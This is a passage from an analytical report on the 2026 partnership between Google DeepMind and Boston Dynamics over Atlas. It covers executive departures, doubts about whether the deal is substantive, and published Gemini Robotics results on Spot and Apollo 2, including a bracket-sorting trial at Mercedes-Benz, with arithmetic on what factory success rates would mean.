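This experiment shows that five months before CES, Boston Dynamics already had a model that followed instructions and moved Atlas's hands and feet together, which no Gemini Robotics model had publicly done. That makes the agreement harder to explain as Google simply rescuing Boston Dynamics.

Google DeepMind could add general knowledge. A supervisor might tell Atlas to set aside any bracket that looks rusty, but a model trained on demonstrations of ordinary sorting may never have encountered rust or the word for it. Gemini's training data include many pictures of rust from the web, and RT-2 had already combined that kind of knowledge with learned movements. Google DeepMind also had a planner for long jobs, data from other robots, and far more computing power than a robot maker can usually afford.

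It was also looking for ways to need fewer demonstrations. Real-world data is expensive, so Parada's team wanted Atlas to handle objects that nobody had shown it in advance. Parada told Crowe that a robot "can learn almost anything you can consistently demonstrate through teleoperation", which excludes any job that an operator can't do well through a headset. She added that robots were still limited in tasks that required sensors they didn't have.

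Crowe reported in January that it was unclear how the agreement would affect Boston Dynamics' work with the Toyota institute and with the RAI Institute, Marc Raibert's Hyundai-funded laboratory. Boston Dynamics lists the RAI partnership as covering reinforcement learning for humanoids, and it produced the 2026 research on training Atlas to crawl and turn cartwheels. This work fits easily with Gemini, because the resulting controllers can carry out movements that Gemini selects. The Toyota partnership's large behaviour model overlaps much more, since it does the same job as a VLA. If Google's partnership replaces one of these, it will probably be Toyota's.

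Boston Dynamics also uses other companies' AI on its commercial robots. Its *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* describes a partnership with FieldAI, which makes its own foundation model for robots on building sites. This work differs from sorting car parts, so the partnership doesn't conflict with the Google agreement. It suggests that Boston Dynamics chooses its AI supplier separately for each robot.

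After talks in Seoul in June 2026, Hyundai and the chipmaker Nvidia deepened an alliance centred on Atlas and a $5.9 billion Korean "AI Valley", according to *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia usually supplies robotics companies with chips and simulation software, which Atlas would need whichever company's model it ran. But Nvidia also develops foundation models for humanoids, so Hyundai has a possible replacement for Google DeepMind among its existing partners. Hyundai has disclosed the price of the Korean project but not of its agreement with Google.

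### Senior staff on the move

About six weeks before CES, Google DeepMind hired Aaron Saunders, Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer, as vice president of hardware engineering. Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025) linked the appointment to Hassabis's plan to make Gemini a sort of operating system for robots. Saunders had spent 22 years at Boston Dynamics, according to The Independent, so he was there throughout Google's ownership and knows what Atlas can do and how the earlier attempt to work with Google went wrong.

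It is less obvious whether this helped Boston Dynamics. Having a former colleague at Google DeepMind makes it easier to settle technical questions, but Boston Dynamics lost its most senior engineer to a company that also works with its competitors.

Saunders has since built a hardware team. In October 2026 he announced a robotics laboratory for it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a short drive from Boston Dynamics' headquarters in Waltham, and invited machinists as well as engineers and researchers to apply, according to Europa Press' *Google DeepMind abrirá un nuevo laboratorio de robótica en EE.UU* (2026). A group that only wrote software wouldn't need machinists, but they may be making test equipment, sensors or hands for other companies' robots, as a supplier would. If Google DeepMind built a complete robot, it would compete with the partners it now depends on. It has announced no such plan,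 but it is recruiting close enough to Boston Dynamics that it could hire away the company's staff.

Boston Dynamics' management changed almost completely after the announcement. Playter left in February, and the chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer followed. Former employees told Jones (2026, *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*) that the board had pushed the executives out because it was unhappy with the company's shrinking lead over its competitors. A spokesperson did not address that claim directly, but said the changes would help the company mass-produce robots. The former employees may have grievances, but their account is consistent with Hyundai's pressure for working humanoids.

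Marc Theermann, the strategy chief, went on to co-found Dynamic Creatures with the AI researcher Farbod Farshidian. The start-up is building huggable robots, according to *The Boston Dynamics spinout building robots you'll actually want to hug* (Garfinkle, 2026). Boston Dynamics had no permanent chief executive for about eight months, which covered most of the partnership's first year. Amanda McMaster, the finance chief, ran the company during that time, according to The Robot Report.

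Rohit Prasad took over as CEO of Boston Dynamics on 7 October, according to KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*. He worked on Alexa and led the development of Nova, Amazon's family of foundation models, after nearly 14 years working on machine learning at the research company Raytheon BBN, according to INDIA New England News' *Boston Dynamics Appoints Rohit Prasad as Chief Executive Officer* (2026). Because he knows what it takes to build such models, he can judge Google DeepMind's better than most robotics executives could, and he might want Boston Dynamics to develop more of its own.

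Chang Jae-hoon, Hyundai's vice chair and the chair of the Boston Dynamics board, welcomed Prasad by listing the company's strengths as its robots, Prasad's record with AI products, and Hyundai's factories and logistics. He did not mention Google. The omission may suggest that the board does not see Gemini as essential to Atlas, though a welcoming statement is weak evidence of that.

### Was it more than a trade-show announcement?

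There are good reasons to doubt that the agreement amounts to much. The companies announced it at a show where Hyundai wanted attention for its robots. They used words such as "aim" and "explore", and gave no price or deadline. Each has other partners who could do at least part of the same job, and the chief executive who presented the deal for Boston Dynamics left within weeks. Technology companies announce many partnerships on these terms, and some never lead to anything.

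The best argument that the agreement is about more than publicity is that a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to give up such scarce robots. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas* also singled out the new fleet as the basis for the joint research. Former employees told Jones that Boston Dynamics was making roughly four Atlas robots a month in 2026. At that rate it would make about 48 a year for Hyundai's training centre and Google DeepMind together. Hyundai's trainers can't use the robots that go to Google DeepMind, and Hyundai wants humanoids in its factories as soon as possible.

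That argument depends on how many robots Google DeepMind gets, and the size of its fleet isn't public. Boston Dynamics said in January that it would start making the production version immediately, but in the spring its spokesperson told Jones that the company was still switching over from the prototype. The company was also increasing its capacity, so the total for the year may be well above 48.

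Staffing is weaker evidence of commitment to the partnership. Google DeepMind's new laboratory is a real investment in robotics, but Saunders's team can work on any maker's robot, and he was hired before the agreement became public. Nobody has said how many people at either company work on combining Atlas and Gemini.

The sceptic is right about the contract, as far as outsiders can tell, but probably wrong about the research. Each company met a practical need of the other's, and Boston Dynamics was willing to share robots it could barely make fast enough. But either could leave without losing much. Google DeepMind would still have Apollo, and Boston Dynamics would still have Hyundai's money and several other sources of AI, so the partnership is likely to last only if Gemini makes Atlas noticeably better at its work.

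## What Gemini models have done on robots since the agreement

By early December 2026, eleven months after the agreement, no Gemini model appears to have controlled Atlas in public. Google DeepMind has published many robot results in that time, all from other machines. Boston Dynamics' Spot has fetched a snack with a Gemini model choosing its actions, and Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, has walked, tied rubbish bags and sorted car parts. These results are the best public evidence of whether Gemini could make Atlas better at its work.

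| Model and month of release (2026) | Robot | Job | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, April | Spot | Reading industrial gauges | 93% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2, July | Spot | Fetching a snack | One demonstration |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July | Apollo 2 | Picking objects up using the whole body | 45.7% to 76.3% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July | Apollo 2 | Five tasks for a five-fingered hand | 32% to 92% |
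| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November | Apollo 2 | Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz plants | 96% |
| Any Gemini model | Atlas | – | None found |

### Reading gauges for Spot

Spot can walk around an industrial plant and photograph its instruments, but a person or a program then has to read the instruments in the photographs. Graesser and Xu (2026) write in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google DeepMind discovered instrument reading as a use for its embodied reasoning (ER) model by working closely with Boston Dynamics. This is the clearest product of the relationship so far, although the January announcement was about Atlas.

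To read a dial, the model has to find the needle and the tick marks, work out the unit from the writing on the face, and sometimes combine the readings of several needles that stand for different decimal places. To read a sight glass, a small window onto the liquid in a tank or pipe, it has to allow for the camera's angle, which distorts the apparent level.

ER 1.6 first zooms in, because a needle in a wide photograph may be only a few pixels across. It then marks points on the enlarged image, runs a short program to calculate proportions from them, and uses its general knowledge to interpret the result. Google DeepMind calls this combination of looking and coding "agentic vision".

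Suppose, for illustration, that the model marks the centre of a pressure gauge, the tip of the needle, and the ticks for 4 and 6 bar. If the ticks are at 100 and 154 degrees around the dial and the needle is at 113.5 degrees, the pressure is

4 + (6 − 4) × (113.5 − 100) ÷ (154 − 100) = 4.5 bar.

The code always does the arithmetic correctly, so the accuracy of the reading depends on where the points are placed. Placing the needle 2.7 degrees too far round would add 0.1 bar to the reading.

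The previous version, ER 1.5, read 23% of instruments correctly. ER 1.6 read 86% correctly, or 93% with agentic vision, which ER 1.5 could not use. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which Google did not build for robots, scored 67%, so much of the improvement may have come from general progress in Gemini.

If Spot photographed 500 gauges a day, a model with 93% accuracy would misread 35 of them, compared with 385 at the old rate. That is accurate enough to help a human inspector, who can send Spot back for another picture when a number looks odd, but not to shut down a pump automatically. Graesser and Xu don't give the number of test images or how close a reading had to be to count as correct, so a plant would need to run its own trial.

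The Information considered the model's other gains incremental, and some of Google DeepMind's own comparisons support that. ER 1.6 was better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at spotting injury risks, by 6% in written descriptions and 10% in videos, but Flash was better at drawing boxes around the right objects on one safety test. The improvement looks larger in a picture of cluttered tools, where ER 1.6 counted the hammers, scissors, paintbrushes and pliers correctly, while ER 1.5 miscounted them and pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't there. A robot with that fault would reach for things that don't exist, but one picture doesn't show how often either model makes the mistake.

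### Sending Spot to fetch something

ER 1.6 only had to interpret pictures, but ER 2, which followed on 30 July, also directed the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which someone asks Spot for a snack in ordinary language and the robot fetches popcorn.

Boston Dynamics provides commands that outside programs can use to send Spot somewhere or move its arm. ER 2 picks the command for each step and uses the video to judge when to move on to the next. It can plan the next step while Spot is still carrying out the previous one, which avoids long pauses. Spot's existing software handles the walking. The same division of work would suit Atlas.

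Hansen and Xu give no success rate for the fetching. Google has published the code, so anyone with a Spot can try it, but Boston Dynamics' competitors and customers can also build similar systems without a research partnership.

Google DeepMind tested the planner more carefully on other robots. It paired ER 2 with a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person operating the robot remotely. A skilled operator can carry out most sensible instructions, so if the job still fails, the problem is probably the plan. ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 in all three setups.

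ER 2 was less good at judging how far a task had progressed. When the researchers divided videos of tasks into five stages, from just started to nearly finished, it chose the right stage 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was much better at finding important moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second delay would do no harm when a robot is putting down a bracket, but it could break a jammed part that the robot needs to release.

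ER 2 also looks for people in the robot's camera images and calls a stop command if someone comes too close. In tests, it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let the robot resume only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory would still need certified protection.

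### Apollo 2 learns to use its whole body

Gemini Robotics 2, the VLA released on the same day as ER 2, was the first in its family to control an entire humanoid. Parada describes telling Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin.

This was new for Gemini, but the electric prototype of Atlas had done similar work almost a year earlier, using the model from Boston Dynamics' partnership with the Toyota Research Institute. Still, Google DeepMind's lack of experience with whole-body movement had been one reason to work with Boston Dynamics, and by July it had begun to gain that experience with another company's robot.

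The success rates below come from Google DeepMind. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives the whole-body results, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the others.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
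| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Insert a part precisely | 89.6% |
| | Collect assorted tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The floor is probably hardest because the robot has to squat or bend while it reaches, which moves its centre of mass just as the hand needs to be accurate. Boston Dynamics specialises in this kind of balance. Parada doesn't explain how much of Apollo 2's balance comes from the VLA and how much from a faster controller underneath it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the balancing Boston Dynamics' software could take over on Atlas.

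Neither Labellerr nor Humanoid Guide gives the number of attempts. The whole-body percentages would fit 29 successes in 38 attempts for the shelf, 26 in 38 for the table and 16 in 35 for the floor, but also many larger numbers. If the smaller numbers are right, the shelf and table results differ by only three successes, which could easily be luck.

The robot's success rate is 92% at unscrewing a light bulb but 36% at screwing one in, even though both tasks use the same hand and similar objects. Unscrewing only requires turning the bulb until it comes loose, while screwing one in requires lining up the thread first, and a small tilt is enough to jam it. Car assembly mostly involves fitting things together, so the 36% figure is more relevant.

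The five hand tasks average 48.8%, or 38% without the unscrewing task. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* also notes how easily the choice of tasks can change the headline figure. Google DeepMind says that handling objects with several fingers remains challenging, according to Humanoid Guide. The simple grippers on the Franka robot did better than the hands on most tasks, although their tasks were different and the robot didn't have to balance. Even so, a carmaker might reasonably ask whether its humanoids need five fingers.

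Speed is another weakness. Parada admits that the robots have "more to advance in movement speed", and the published success rates don't show how long each attempt took. A robot that always succeeds but takes three minutes to do a one-minute job would still hold up a production line.

### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. The success rate rose by between 30% and 100%, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

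Those increases are relative to the earlier model's success rates, as the Chinese technology site 智东西 explains in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model therefore succeeded at most 50% of the time where the rate doubled, and at most about 77% of the time where it rose by 30%.

Success rates on some individual tasks rose by more than the averages. They went from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The 0% for the dustpan is hard to compare with the 32% reported in July, because the robot, the hand or the exact task may have differed. Google DeepMind advertises "human-level dexterity" on the new model's product page, although an adult would normally succeed with a dustpan far more than 52% of the time.

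The most useful result for Hyundai came from the factories of a competitor, Mercedes-Benz. Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz put the Apollo 2 robot on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of a bin in the order they would be used on the line and placed them in containers. An ER model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

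This is almost exactly the job Hyundai plans to give Atlas in 2028. Google's robot arms also reached 96% in 2018, but back then lifting any object counted as success. Apollo 2 had to pick the right bracket and put it in the right place, in a factory, using a hand with 22 degrees of freedom.

Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved the model and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, according to the Chinese newspaper 科创板日报 in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). Cardenas is selling the robot, and Google has invested in Apptronik, so both companies had reason to make the trial look good. But if he is right about the small drop, the common worry that laboratory results won't carry over to real work does not apply here.

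Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). There is also no published count of how often a person stepped in, for example to pick up a dropped bracket or shake the bin.

A robot that succeeds in 24 of 25 attempts scores 96%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. If it scored 96% over 1,000 attempts, that range would narrow to about 94.6% to 97%.

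It is also unclear what counted as one attempt. If it was a single bracket, the robot gets one bracket in 25 wrong. If it was a container of ten brackets, all of which had to be right, the robot would get about 99.6% of brackets right and be much closer to ready.

### What a production line needs

Suppose 96% is the robot's success rate for each bracket, and it supplies one bracket per car on a line that makes 60 cars an hour. It would then fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, or about once every 25 minutes.

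That may be tolerable, because the robot fills its containers before they reach the line, which leaves time to correct mistakes. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, one robot would take up about 38 minutes of the worker's shift. In principle, one attendant could look after about 12 robots, as long as the robots didn't fail at the same time and the attendant knew when each had failed.

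An unnoticed failure is more serious because the wrong bracket then goes to the assembly line. If the planner detected nine out of ten failures and the robot retried those picks, it would catch 36 of the 40 failures in 1,000 picks, and about 35 of the retries would succeed. That would leave one or two detected failures and four undetected ones. Better failure detection would then help the factory more than better picking, so ER 2's difficulty in judging progress is a practical problem.

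Assembly is less forgiving, because one job involves many steps. If each step succeeds 96% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that ten steps in a row all succeed is

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66.

About one car in three would need help. For the whole sequence to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Limiting the robot to one failure in a shift of 480 cars would require a success rate of about 99.98% for each step, with failures at roughly one two-hundredth of the Mercedes-Benz failure rate.

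Real failures tend to cluster rather than occur independently, perhaps because one batch of brackets is unusually shiny or a bin is badly tangled. Clustering raises the share of ten-step jobs that succeed above 66%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cars, but it also makes second attempts less useful.

Some robots have already done better on narrow jobs. Robots trained with RL-100, a method that starts with human demonstrations and continues with trial and error, completed all 1,000 test runs across eight tasks. Their true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so a factory operator would want a longer test. CLIFT turned a robot's failures into new training examples for Google's On-Device model, the version that runs on the robot itself. After two rounds, performance on several precise tasks was nearly perfect. Hyundai, which has a training centre, could do the same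 with Atlas.

### The missing Atlas results

Google DeepMind had at least two obvious occasions to show Atlas but used Apollo 2 both times. In July, it introduced whole-body control and mentioned Boston Dynamics only among the partners it thanked. In November, it described a factory trial. Its page for Gemini Robotics 2.5 says the model can control any type of robot but doesn't mention Atlas.

The companies may still have run Gemini on Atlas in private. Joint research was due to start some months after January, and Boston Dynamics was still switching from the prototype to the production version in the spring, so Google DeepMind may have had its robots for only part of the year. The first published results on Apptronik's Apollo came in March 2025, and whole-body control of Apollo 2 followed sixteen months later. At that pace, counting from the January agreement, Atlas would reach the same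 stage in May 2027.

The companies' silence is a little harder to explain because Google DeepMind says its On-Device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours. Atlas ought to benefit, too, from what the researchers learned on Apollo. A simple demonstration of Atlas standing at a table and putting a bracket in a box should have been possible by November. Perhaps the companies thought this was not interesting enough to publish, since Atlas had already done more with Toyota's model. Hyundai may also prefer to save good results for its own events, or the results may not be good yet.

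The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence of trouble, but it means the most important evidence for the partnership is missing. The results on Apollo 2 make it more likely that Gemini could sort parts with Atlas, but they can't show that it would do so better than Boston Dynamics' existing software. To show that, someone would have to run both on the same robot with the same bin of parts, and publish the number of attempts and how often people had to help.
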